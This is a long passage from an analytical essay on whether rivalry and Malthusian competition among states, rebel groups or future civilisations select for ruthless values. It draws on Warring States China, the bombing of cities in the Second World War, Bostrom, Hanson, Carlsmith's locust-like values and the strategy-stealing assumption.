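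It is harder to show that such institutions change what people value. Propaganda can certainly change values. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic half a century later than Germans born before or after them. But the Nazis deliberately taught hatred, so this is poor evidence that an arms race would produce it as a by-product.

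Conscription may even have the opposite effect. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker (2011) used the American draft lottery of 1969, which ranked young men by birth date, as a natural experiment. Men whose numbers put them at greater risk of going to Vietnam turned more strongly against the war and became more liberal, and some of the effects lasted for decades. The remaining possibility is habituation, in which people who do harsh things for long enough stop minding. This surely happens to some soldiers, but it is much less clear whether it happens to whole governments.

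Fear can also lead a state to impose its values on its neighbours. Jervis describes how Austria, surrounded by strong powers after the Napoleonic Wars, worried that revolutions abroad would encourage revolution at home. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the governments of smaller states. Britain, which was safer because of the sea, rejected this claim. Insecure great powers may therefore make smaller states more alike by force, even if the great powers still disagree with each other.

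### Warring States China

Waltz supported his argument with the example of the ancient Chinese states, which fought each other for more than four centuries. He wrote that "where political entities of whatever sort compete freely, substantive and stylistic characteristics are similar." In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui agrees about the similarity but points out that the competition ended when one state, Qin, conquered all the others.

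For the first three centuries the balance of power mostly worked. An alliance led by Qi stopped Chu's expansion in 656 BC, Jin stopped it again in 632, and Wei's attempts to subdue its neighbours failed in the mid-fourth century when Qi intervened. Qin was a fairly weak and defensive state on the western edge of the system. In 356 BC its rulers began reforms modelled on those of earlier contenders, especially Wei, and carried them further than anyone else had.

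They removed the nobility from government and set up an administration that reached down to individual households. They gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything his family produced above subsistence, about two-thirds of its output by one estimate. All men owed military service. Soldiers could win land, honours and servants for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion, surrender or defeat.

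By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC. It won 47 of those 51. Qin also deceived its rivals. In 341 BC a Qin general invited Wei's commander to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 BC Qin's king promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Chu did so but received only six *li*.

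The other six states could have united against Qin, as diplomats urged, but they were too busy trying to take land from each other. More than a quarter of the wars in the later period involved attacks among these six, and alliances responded to Qin's 51 wars only eight times. The rivals had become alike in opportunism as well as in administration, and their shared opportunism made them worse at restraining Qin, the most dangerous of them.

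The states adapted by copying each other's reforms, and selection followed when Qin eliminated its rivals. The argument from diversification assumes that the various powers survive. The average of the Chinese states' values stopped mattering in 221 BC, when Qin, one of the harshest competitors, became the only ruler.

Qin's institutions seem to have been indifferent to suffering rather than cruel. They used terrible punishments to get taxes, soldiers and obedience, and there is little sign that suffering was itself the purpose. The dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after Qin conquered its rivals. The Han dynasty that followed kept much of Qin's administrative structure, but in 167 BC a Han emperor abolished the punishments that mutilated offenders. This suggests that some of the harshness faded after the rivalry that had encouraged it ended.

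The same rivalry also gave ordinary people some bargaining power. Victoria Tin-bor Hui's book on the subject argues that basic citizenship rights emerged in China long before Europe, according to the Kroc Institute's profile *Victoria Tin-bor Hui*. Rulers who needed peasants to fight and farm had reason to offer them land and some legal protection. In Hui's account, unification weakened those bargains because an emperor without rivals had less need of willing subjects. Warring States China is therefore a warning about where an arms race may lead, but weak evidence that competitive pressure was harmful in every respect.

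### Why Europe turned out differently

Early modern Europe was also divided among warring states, but no state conquered all of it. Hui (2010) describes the outcome there as the exact opposite of China's, because losing states usually kept a place in the system and small states usually survived.

The historian Walter Scheidel thinks Europe was lucky that nothing like the Roman Empire ever emerged again, according to Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019). In Rorotoko's *Escape from Rome* (2020), he traces economic growth and the spread of liberating values to 1,500 years of competition between states and between groups within them. Rulers often accepted people and ideas that another ruler had rejected. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, for example, well over 100,000 Huguenots escaped to Protestant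 countries, which were often glad to have their skills.

Hui attributes the difference between the two systems to how their rulers raised money and men. She calls Qin's measures self-strengthening reforms because they made the state more capable and each conquest easier to exploit. European kings relied more on what she calls self-weakening expedients, such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing from financiers, letting private contractors collect taxes and selling public offices. These methods produced an army quickly but ruined the treasury and left the king dependent on people he couldn't control. European rulers were also less systematic than Qin in using bribery and deceit to split their opponents. France moved towards self-strengthening after the revolution of 1789, with mass conscription and careers open to talent, and then came closer than anyone else to dominating the continent.

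In Hui's account, Europe's states survived partly because their rulers were bad at mobilising for conquest. That is not very reassuring, because a future competitor that could easily govern conquered territory might behave more like Qin. Hui does not treat either history as the normal one. She thinks the same competitive processes can lead to more than one stable result, depending on strategy and circumstances, and two cases are too few to tell which result is more likely.

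European states also stayed different from each other in ways that mattered to their inhabitants. Hui notes in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-Making* that even within Europe, the sociologist Charles Tilly found several routes to a powerful state, depending on the mix of coercion and capital. Russia's tsars forced serfs and nobles to supply their armies, while the Dutch Republic borrowed from its merchants. Both could fight major wars, but ordinary people lived much better in Amsterdam than on a Russian estate.

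Outside Europe the same powers were far more alike. Portugal, Spain, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Denmark differed in religion and constitution and often fought each other, but all took part in the Atlantic slave trade, which carried off about 12.5 million Africans. It made little difference to the enslaved that Europe had many rulers. The correlation between rival powers can therefore be low in how they treat their own subjects but very high in how they treat outsiders. Scheidel traces slavery and ruthless exploitation, among other developments, to Europe's fragmentation, which he says caused much suffering around the world.

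### City bombing and poison gas

The Second World War allows a closer comparison, because the same governments gave up one form of restraint and kept another.

On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring countries to promise not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, and for months British bombers over German cities dropped mostly leaflets. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry east of the Rhine. The bombers had to fly at night to survive, and a review in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the air staff told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people.

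The United States went through a similar change. Its commanders in Europe favoured daylight attacks on particular factories and railways, though cloud often made their bombing almost as indiscriminate as Britain's. Over Japan, American bombers switched in March 1945 to burning cities at night. The first major raid on Tokyo killed roughly 100,000 people, and the atomic bombs followed in August.

In World War II, the main European belligerents had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation. Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that could not retaliate with gas.

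The threat of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and Germany could also retaliate for the bombing of cities, and did. Gas was probably avoided partly because it was less useful. Troops had masks, the wind could change, and contaminated ground slowed the attacker. The limit on gas was also clearer, since any use would have been an obvious breach of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Bombing could spread gradually from a railway yard to the streets around it, with each side pointing to what the other had just done. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro emphasised the culture of the armed services. British airmen had justified their independence from the army and navy by promising strategic bombing, while many soldiers regarded gas as a nuisance and slightly dishonourable.

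The governments that held back from using gas in battle were not necessarily humane. In July 1944 Churchill asked his planners to consider using gas on German cities, and they advised against it. The German government murdered Jews on an enormous scale in gas chambers while its army kept its gas shells in storage. That crime came out of Nazi ideology and did nothing to help Germany win, and Germany's enemies did not imitate it. An arms race gives rivals a reason to copy what they think will bring victory, but no similar reason to copy cruelty that brings no advantage.

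The actions of Britain and the United States after 1945 suggest that they had bombed cities largely as a means to an end. They helped to rebuild West Germany and Japan, and in 1948 and 1949 their aircraft supplied West Berlin with food and coal. A government that had come to want German suffering for its own sake would hardly have done this. But some of the public did want more destruction. In a *Fortune* poll late in 1945, nearly a quarter of Americans said their country should have quickly dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender.

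The old restraint didn't simply come back, however. American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities and towns between 1950 and 1953, and for decades both sides in the Cold War planned nuclear attacks that would have killed tens of millions of civilians. Planners used to burning cities may have lost an inhibition for good, or they may have been responding to a new rival as they had to the last one. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Cold War began before anyone could see how these governments would behave in a long peace. In 1977 an addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibited treating a whole town as a single target, and Britain later ratified it. The United States never did, but its air force came to rely on guided weapons, which made it much easier to spare civilians. The record shows a large change in conduct, some lasting indifference towards enemy civilians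 and little sign that either government became cruel.

### Why rivals don't simply agree to stop

If rivals act harshly only because they are competing, they should want to escape the competition. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses arms races as an example of a negative-sum dynamic, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. All sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. The solution is to coordinate, and Carlsmith finds it encouraging that no side wants the waste. He considers this an easier problem than competing with rivals whose values themselves give them an advantage.

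States have sometimes agreed to limit an arms race. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and the larger navies scrapped ships they had already built or started. The agreement lasted until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s under a government with much greater ambitions in Asia. Jervis described this kind of problem when he wrote that leaders cannot bind their successors, since new people come to power and values can shift.

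Assadi lists such commitment problems, along with asymmetric information, among the main obstacles to coordination. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Inspections help even when they can't prevent cheating, because a state that learns of a breach in time can rearm. In the stag hunt above, the chance to rearm would raise the value of being the only unarmed side from −8 towards 1. The confidence a state needs before it will hold back would then fall from 91 per cent towards 50.

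Agreement also gets harder as the number of powers grows. Suppose ten states consider disarming, a single cheat could conquer the rest, and each state thinks every other is 95 per cent likely to comply. With only two states, 95 per cent would pass the 91 per cent threshold. With ten, if the others decide independently, the chance that all nine comply is only 63 per cent, and each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to comply for the combined chance to pass the threshold. If the nine were certain to act alike, the chance would stay at 95 per cent. Correlation between powers can therefore make an agreement easier to trust.

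All this assumes that the rivals still dislike the race. Jervis points out that people in a military-industrial complex may come to value weapons for their own sake, which makes restraint harder even for a state that is content with what it has. An agreement is therefore more likely to succeed early, before too many people have built careers and beliefs around the rivalry.

Whether a competition is negative-sum depends only on its effect on the participants. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting each other over it. They succeeded, and the partition caused no war between them. No African ruler had a seat at the conference, and one of its beneficiaries was King Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents in the Congo went on to extract rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and murder.

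## Does Malthusian competition remove every value except growth?

Rivals in an arms race usually want something besides weapons, so an agreement to stop can appeal to all of them. According to a bleaker argument, a long enough competition for resources would leave only powers that want nothing but growth.

The argument goes back to the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that population tends to grow exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly. Population therefore catches up with the food supply, and misery stops it from growing further. In this Malthusian condition, resources are only just enough to sustain the people who depend on them. People who use resources for anything besides survival and reproduction, such as music or kindness to strangers, leave fewer descendants.

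A popular fable applies this to rats on a fertile island. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once their numbers grow and food runs short, a group that gives up art to look for food loses slightly fewer of its young in each generation, and eventually no artists remain. A group that limits its litters for the common good also disappears, while one that turns to cannibalism may do very well. This can happen even if no rat dislikes art or enjoys cruelty.

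### How a small cost adds up

Suppose there are two lineages, and each grows in proportion to what it spends on growth. The first spends everything on growth, while the second sets aside a fraction c of its resources for something else. In each generation the second lineage's growth factor is 1 − c times that of the first, so after t generations:

ratio of second to first = starting ratio × (1 − c)ᵗ

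If c is 1 per cent, the ratio halves about every 69 generations. After 1,000 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent, of its starting value. Even if the second lineage began with 99 per cent of the population, it would end up with less than half of one per cent.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that the losers of such a contest may run out of resources and die out, or may survive as a shrinking share of the population. If resources expand fast enough for the first lineage to grow by 2 per cent per generation, the second still grows by about 1 per cent. After 1,000 generations, the second is 17,000 times its original size and the first is 400 million times. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, because the winners take resources that the others would have put to better use. The losers' survival also does not help anyone who suffers under the winners.

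Strong selection undermines the argument from diversification, because the average across powers shifts towards the values of whichever power devotes the fewest resources to anything except growth, until almost no other values count. Starting with more powers then makes things worse, since each additional power might be one that cares only about growth. The winner's descendants may later split into many rival powers, but these would probably be very similar because they share an ancestor.

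### Farming and the modern exception

Competition has imposed a way of life on most of humanity before. Assadi gives the example of farming, which produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming societies could support more people, so they tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake because nobody chose it.

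This example shows that competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off, but it is weaker evidence that competition strips away values. Farmers went on feasting, worshipping and making music, and they built temples, which produced no food. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, or roughly 260 generations. A custom that reduced its followers' numbers by 1 per cent each generation, relative to people without it, would by now have cut the ratio of followers to non-followers to about 7 per cent of its starting value. Customs that use up time and resources are still common, so they must have slowed growth by less than that, brought benefits in return, or spread by persuasion faster than selection removed them.

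The blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, by a historian of Rome, accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but argues that the premises have rarely been true. Populations before the industrial age grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming method often came along before they reached the limit of their resources. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, without settling at a limit. Even at the limit, some comforts have little effect on birth rates. Two peasants may each eat 3,000 calories a day, but one has a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a mud hut and a well. Whether ordinary people get such things depends heavily on how their society is organised.

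The last two centuries provide even stronger evidence against Malthus. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer and better educated, and farmers can already grow enough food for the 10.5 billion people expected when world population peaks later this century.

Assadi warns that this period may be brief. Incomes are now far above subsistence and still rising, so people can afford to pursue things that don't help them compete. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then push it back to subsistence. If technology had also slowed by then, rapid change would no longer hold selection back.

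Bostrom adds that human desires are poorly matched to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly anyone does. If technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would probably come to favour people who wanted children for their own sake or who hated contraception. Culture could cause the same change sooner. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women had about nine children each. However, a high birth rate doesn't guarantee that a creed will spread. If a couple has eight children and 80 per cent leave the faith, fewer than two remain to replace their parents.

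### Minds that can copy themselves

Slow human reproduction may not restrain future populations. Bostrom considers a world of uploads, which are working computer copies of human brains. An upload could duplicate itself almost instantly, and the copy would start as an adult, so the population might double in days or less. At one generation a day, the 1,000 generations in the calculation above would take less than three years.

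No supply of resources could keep up with this for long. If a civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would grow eightfold between its thousandth and two-thousandth years. A population that doubled only once a century would grow 1,024-fold in the same time. Bostrom concludes that if uploads could reproduce freely, their average income would fall close to subsistence, and any programme that guaranteed each of them an income would soon go bankrupt.

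Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, the most successful uploads do nothing but repetitive work. They may be conscious, but they have no time for friendship, games or love. In the second, uploads hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making, because it is cheaper than doing these things themselves. Eventually the economy is rich and technologically advanced, but no one conscious is left to enjoy it.

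Both outcomes would be catastrophes in Bostrom's view, but the second would contain no suffering, because nobody would be there to suffer, while the first might contain an enormous amount, depending on what makes a mind productive. Assadi suggests that competition among digital minds might favour more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly, and nobody knows which. In the past, the human body set some limit to how badly an employer or slaveholder could profitably treat people, since workers without food or sleep get little done. Anyone who could edit a worker's mind might be able to escape that limit by removing the exhaustion but keeping the fear.

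Play and art might survive if they served to advertise a person's qualities. A peacock's huge tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and people may dance or write poetry partly to display similar qualities. Bostrom doubts that this would save much. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. They might also prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank today prefers account statements to an expensive watch. Some displays, such as the macho posturing that leads to gang violence, aren't worth saving.

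Bostrom wants only to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing good results, and he does not predict either outcome. But he argues that if such outcomes are the default, only a singleton could prevent them. When several powers compete, one that protected leisure within its borders would lose ground to those that didn't.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economic theory to argue that a race to settle space could produce Malthusian pressure at the frontier, despite how much space there is. In the model, colonists settle a star, build up their resources and launch probes to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

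Suppose each colony at the frontier launches a thousand probes and ten survive to found colonies. Some colonies could then sacrifice part of this growth for speed, by launching earlier or by building faster probes that take more resources to build. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until, on average, only one probe from each colony survived. Colonists at the frontier would therefore grow rapidly at each star and lose nearly all their probes on the way to the next. If the probes carried minds capable of suffering, these losses could be terrible in themselves.

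The colonists at the frontier would be those who mainly valued whatever kept them there. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. They would not use resources that took too long to yield a benefit, and they would leave some stars uncolonised. Slower settlers with other values might follow and use what was left. Hanson says neglecting these slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis. The model gives a strong reason to expect growth-minded colonists at the frontier, but a much weaker reason to expect them to end up with everything.

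It also depends on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) argues that whether future colonists strip their surroundings or try to preserve them will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a lot from selection because most living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, but people might coordinate more widely.

The effect of competition also depends on the number of generations. According to *Space races*, Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas probes that travelled much further would need only a few. If the whole expansion took ten generations, and one lineage spent 1 per cent of its resources on things other than growth, the ratio of its resources to those of a rival that spent everything on growth would fall by only about 10 per cent.

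### Values that can wait

A lineage may not have to give up growth for its other values in every generation. Selection acts on behavior, and a patient agent can behave almost exactly like its growth-minded rivals until nothing is left to compete for.

Two neighbouring civilisations could begin to colonise an empty universe at the same time, one wanting only to expand and the other wanting to fill the universe with happy people. The second could order its probes to expand at nearly full speed and start building homes only when no reachable galaxy is left to claim. The probes must already carry vast amounts of information, so these orders would add almost nothing to their weight. If the orders slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, then after 10 billion light years the second civilisation would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days' travel at close to the speed of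 light.

Even a handicap this small would be decisive if the race went on forever. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so there are only finitely many to claim. The table shows how the size and timing of the handicap affect the lineage's size relative to a rival that spends only on growth, as a percentage of the starting ratio.

| Spending on other ends | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
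|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every generation | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% in every generation | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% in every generation | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% once | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Nothing until the race is over | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A patient civilisation would have to keep its original purpose for billions of years. Computers can check copies against each other and correct errors, which makes digital instructions far more stable than genes. Assadi notes that if AI systems drifted from their goals, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state. Bostrom agrees that advanced civilisations could probably prevent simple copying errors, but is less confident that they could prevent changes that come from learning, from new abilities or from combining parts of different minds. To rule out those changes, a civilisation might have to forbid nearly all experiment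 and growth.

The race might also continue after civilisations have claimed every galaxy. If attackers had the advantage in space, the patient civilisation could never safely stop arming and start building homes. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage, but doesn't share their certainty. One reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent, which is a guess because nobody has built the weapons involved.

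Postponement also works much better for some values than for others. A civilisation can put off building concert halls for a billion years and still build them, but it cannot undo cruelty it commits in the meantime. If the fastest way to expand relied on suffering workers, a civilisation that refused to use them would expand more slowly in every generation. The slowdown might be tiny, and there would be none if painless machines worked just as well. A civilisation that used suffering workers only until the race ended would still have caused their suffering.

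### Agents that want only to consume

A civilisation that means to use a galaxy later has a reason not to burn it now. Carlsmith imagines that someone could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one about 1 per cent faster. A civilisation that wanted happy people would be reluctant to do this, and so would an AI that wanted only to make paper clips (a stock example of a pointless goal), because neither could then use the galaxy for what it wanted. If the two were rivals, each might burn galaxies to keep up with the other, but both would gain from an agreement to stop.

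They couldn't make such an agreement with an agent that had what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Such an agent wants to burn the galaxy, so a promise from its rivals to burn less would give it no reason to do the same. It would be just as happy to build weapons, so a disarmament treaty wouldn't tempt it either. It might agree to divide territory if a war threatened to destroy what it hoped to consume, but it wouldn't agree to consume its own share more slowly.

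Carlsmith complains that people too often confuse this problem with wasteful competition that every participant would like to end. Locust-like values are his main counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so gain as much influence per unit of resources. They are a counterexample because a humane civilisation that copied the burning would destroy what it was competing for.

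Locust-like agents could arise without anyone creating them deliberately. Carlsmith suggests that agents may gain an edge by coming to value for its own sake what they once wanted only as a means, as officials in an arms race may come to love weapons. Assadi similarly compares goals that no longer help agents compete to the feet that whales and dolphins lost. But a goal that doesn't hinder agents during the race would not face the same pressure, at least if agents could copy themselves exactly. Locust-like agents would have a lasting advantage only if extreme waste made them faster or stronger. Whether it would depends on the physics of space travel and space warfare, in which Carlsmith claims no expertise.

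Carlsmith also doubts that a world of such agents would be as bleak as its name suggests. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too, whereas Bostrom fears that competition could eliminate consciousness. They might cooperate with each other, though Carlsmith sees less reason to expect kindness to the weak. They might also differ from one another. Competitiveness may not be a single ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The winner can also depend on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The result might be something like an ecosystem, with many strategies that keep changing.

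Carlsmith is still not persuaded that unrestrained competition would be safe. If consciousness survives, the future would be less empty, but also more alarming to anyone worried about suffering, because conscious beings can suffer. He compares the question to how people feel about nature today, which some admire and others find appalling. Most wild animals die young, many of them from hunger, disease or predators.

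## Does competition reward ruthless values, or only ruthless methods?

An officer who shells a hospital may enjoy it, feel nothing, or hate it but believe the war depends on it. If competition rewards only the shelling, all three officers can win, and the powers that survive a long rivalry will have values as varied as at the start. If competition also favours officers who enjoy it or feel nothing, the survivors will have harsher values on average, and dividing power will protect the world less.

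### Who gets to the top

Some of the competition that shapes a state's values is among the people who want to rule it. In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the cruelty of totalitarian governments was no accident. He wrote that a dictator who tries to run a whole society soon has to choose "between disregard of ordinary morals and failure" (text republished by FEE, a free-market foundation). Dictators with scruples can abandon them, which is adaptation, or lose power to someone who has none, which is selection. Hayek added that people agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive plan, which helps leaders who give them an enemy to hate. A police state also has jobs that decent people refuse, so willingness to be cruel becomes a way to get promoted.

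Hayek was writing about one kind of state and admired competition in markets. The chapter's related warning, that democratic governments which plan the economy must become dictatorial or give up, seems too strong, because Britain's Labour government, elected in 1945, nationalised coal, the railways and steel, then lost the 1951 election and left office peacefully. The argument that the winner's traits depend on what the contest demands holds up better. The ability to frighten colleagues helps someone win a struggle inside a secret police force, but it is less useful in an election, which rewards people who can please millions of strangers.

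In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann look at the personalities of those who win. They use four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits strongly. For example, Hitler ordered the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. A crew filmed their deaths, and according to the minister Albert Speer, Hitler had the film shown over and over.

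Of the four traits, only sadism is a taste for cruelty for its own sake, and it's hard to see how it would help anyone win power. Machiavellianism and narcissism are more useful, because they often come with a strong desire for power. But the traits tend to occur together, so a contest that rewards one of them also tends to favour people with the others. Suppose that manipulativeness and sadism both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. People who are two standard deviations above the mean in manipulativeness will then average one standard deviation above the mean in sadism. About 1 per cent of them will be extreme sadists (more than three standard deviations above the mean), compared with 0.13 per cent of the whole population. If a contest selected rulers with that level of manipulativeness, extreme sadists would be nearly eight times as common among them as in the whole population,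 even if cruelty gave no advantage.

It is uncertain whether real contests work like this. Althaus and Baumann say only that people with dark traits might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. They admit that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the great atrocities better than personality does, and that historians probably look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Some people who rose in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, governed fairly well.

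There is better evidence that an autocrat's character matters once he is in power. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with how a country is doing. Economic growth often changed afterwards in autocracies, but much less in democracies. The change was more dramatic in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks, the new leaders ordered the release of about 1.2 million prisoners, most of them serving short sentences. The Korean War was still going on, so rivalry with the West evidently hadn't required a camp system of that size.

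Many powers may choose their rulers through similar contests, which would weaken the argument from diversification. Similar contests would make the rulers' values drift in the same direction. A shared shock, such as a worldwide depression, would also correlate their values if it made the contests more violent in many countries at once.

### Extremists who may not believe it

Civil wars are a useful place to look for the difference between values and methods because many armed groups compete for the same recruits and money. Walter (2017), in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, argues that an extreme ideology gives a rebel group organisational advantages, especially where several groups are competing, the rule of law is weak and the government is bad. It helps the group attract fighters, keep them loyal, and persuade supporters that its leaders won't become corrupt once they win. A review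 from the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF gives the example of Syria, where Islamic State was far better at getting recruits and money than the moderate Free Syrian Army.

By 2016, Salafi jihadists made up most of the militant groups in Syria, half of those in Somalia and a third of those in Iraq. Many analysts took this as a sign that people in those countries had become more radical. Walter argues instead that rebel leaders under such conditions have strong reasons to adopt an extreme ideology even if they don't believe it. If so, competition changes what leaders profess, and perhaps what they do, without changing what they want.

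Leaders who adopt an extreme ideology only as a tactic may find the pretence hard to keep up. If the ideology attracts true believers, they will fill the organisation and supply its next generation of commanders. A leader who later wanted to make peace would have to persuade followers who had joined because the group promised never to compromise. So competition may end up rewarding sincere fanatics, even if at first it rewarded leaders who were only pretending.

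Extremism also has disadvantages in these wars. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* finds that revolutionary socialist rebels provoked a powerful counter-mobilisation, because the regimes they threatened had so much to lose. Joyce and Fortna, in *Extremism and Terrorism*, point out that arguments linking extremism to terrorism are often circular, because observers label groups extremist for doing extreme things. They instead define extremism by how far a group's goals are from the status quo, so its methods can be studied separately. A group that wants to transform society completely might refuse to harm civilians, while one that wants only a small border change might bomb markets.

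### The price of scruples between states

Rivalry between states may favour the unscrupulous in the same two ways that Hayek saw within states. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a period of explosive growth driven by AI, in which a country that protected the environment or gave legal rights to digital minds might fall behind one that did neither. This would select for the least conscientious countries. The conscientious country might instead adapt by lowering its standards to keep up.

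When economies grow faster, a country whose moral rules slow its growth falls behind its rivals more quickly. Suppose the rules reduce its growth rate by a tenth. If its rival grows by 3 per cent a year, the country grows by 2.7 per cent, and after ten years its economy is about 3 per cent smaller than it would have been without the rules. If the rival's economy doubles every year, the same proportional reduction leaves the country's economy about 40 per cent smaller after ten years. A government that could keep to its principles in ordinary times might no longer be able to when growth is that fast.

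Callousness may also help a group make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a group that values many human lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to destroy them, so weapons suited to blackmail would mostly help reckless and callous groups. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements such as Nazism and Stalinism, similarly argues that people are more likely to believe a threat to start a nuclear war if it comes from a hateful fanatic than from an affable prime minister.

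Governments with more ordinary values can still make some terrible threats believable. For decades the Western democracies threatened to answer a nuclear attack in kind, and the Soviet Union took them seriously. It's harder for them to make a threat of unprovoked attack believable. President Nixon tried to make his threats as believable as a fanatic's by encouraging North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to think he might do anything to end the war in Vietnam, and in October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. Neither government gave him the concessions he wanted.

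### Copying the winner's strategy

Nixon was trying to copy a strategy without sharing the values that usually go with it. If this were always possible, ruthless powers would have no lasting advantage over humane ones. The assumption that it is always possible is called the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith traces to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The name comes from a proof that, in board games such as noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same plan.

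Suppose that humane powers control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a cruel power controls 1 per cent. The humane powers can organise themselves into 99 groups, each as large as the cruel power, and each group can do whatever the cruel power does to gain influence. If it builds missiles or puts off every pleasure in order to invest, they all do the same. On average, each group should end up with as much as the cruel power, which leaves 99 per cent of the world in humane hands. When the contest is over, the humane groups can use what they have gained for humane ends. Competition will have changed how everyone behaved, but not what they wanted or how much power each set of values had.

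In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Jessica Taylor proved a version of this argument. A game is unit-sum if the players divide a fixed total between them, and symmetric if the rules treat all players alike. Taylor showed that, in such a game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total, for any whole number k above 1, as long as it knows the other side's strategy. With 100 players, one of them cruel, k is 100 and the proof goes as follows:

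1. The 99 humane players find out the cruel player's strategy, including the odds if it acts at random.
2. Each of them adopts that strategy independently.
3. All 100 players are now doing the same thing under the same rules, so each can expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to the whole, so each player expects a hundredth of it, and the humane players together expect 99 hundredths.

Each humane player in this proof copies the cruel player separately, so the humane players don't need to share any secret. This means the larger side isn't at a disadvantage, even though small groups keep secrets more easily than large ones. If the cruel side were a team of five, the humane players would form teams of five, and each team would need only as much secrecy as its opponents.

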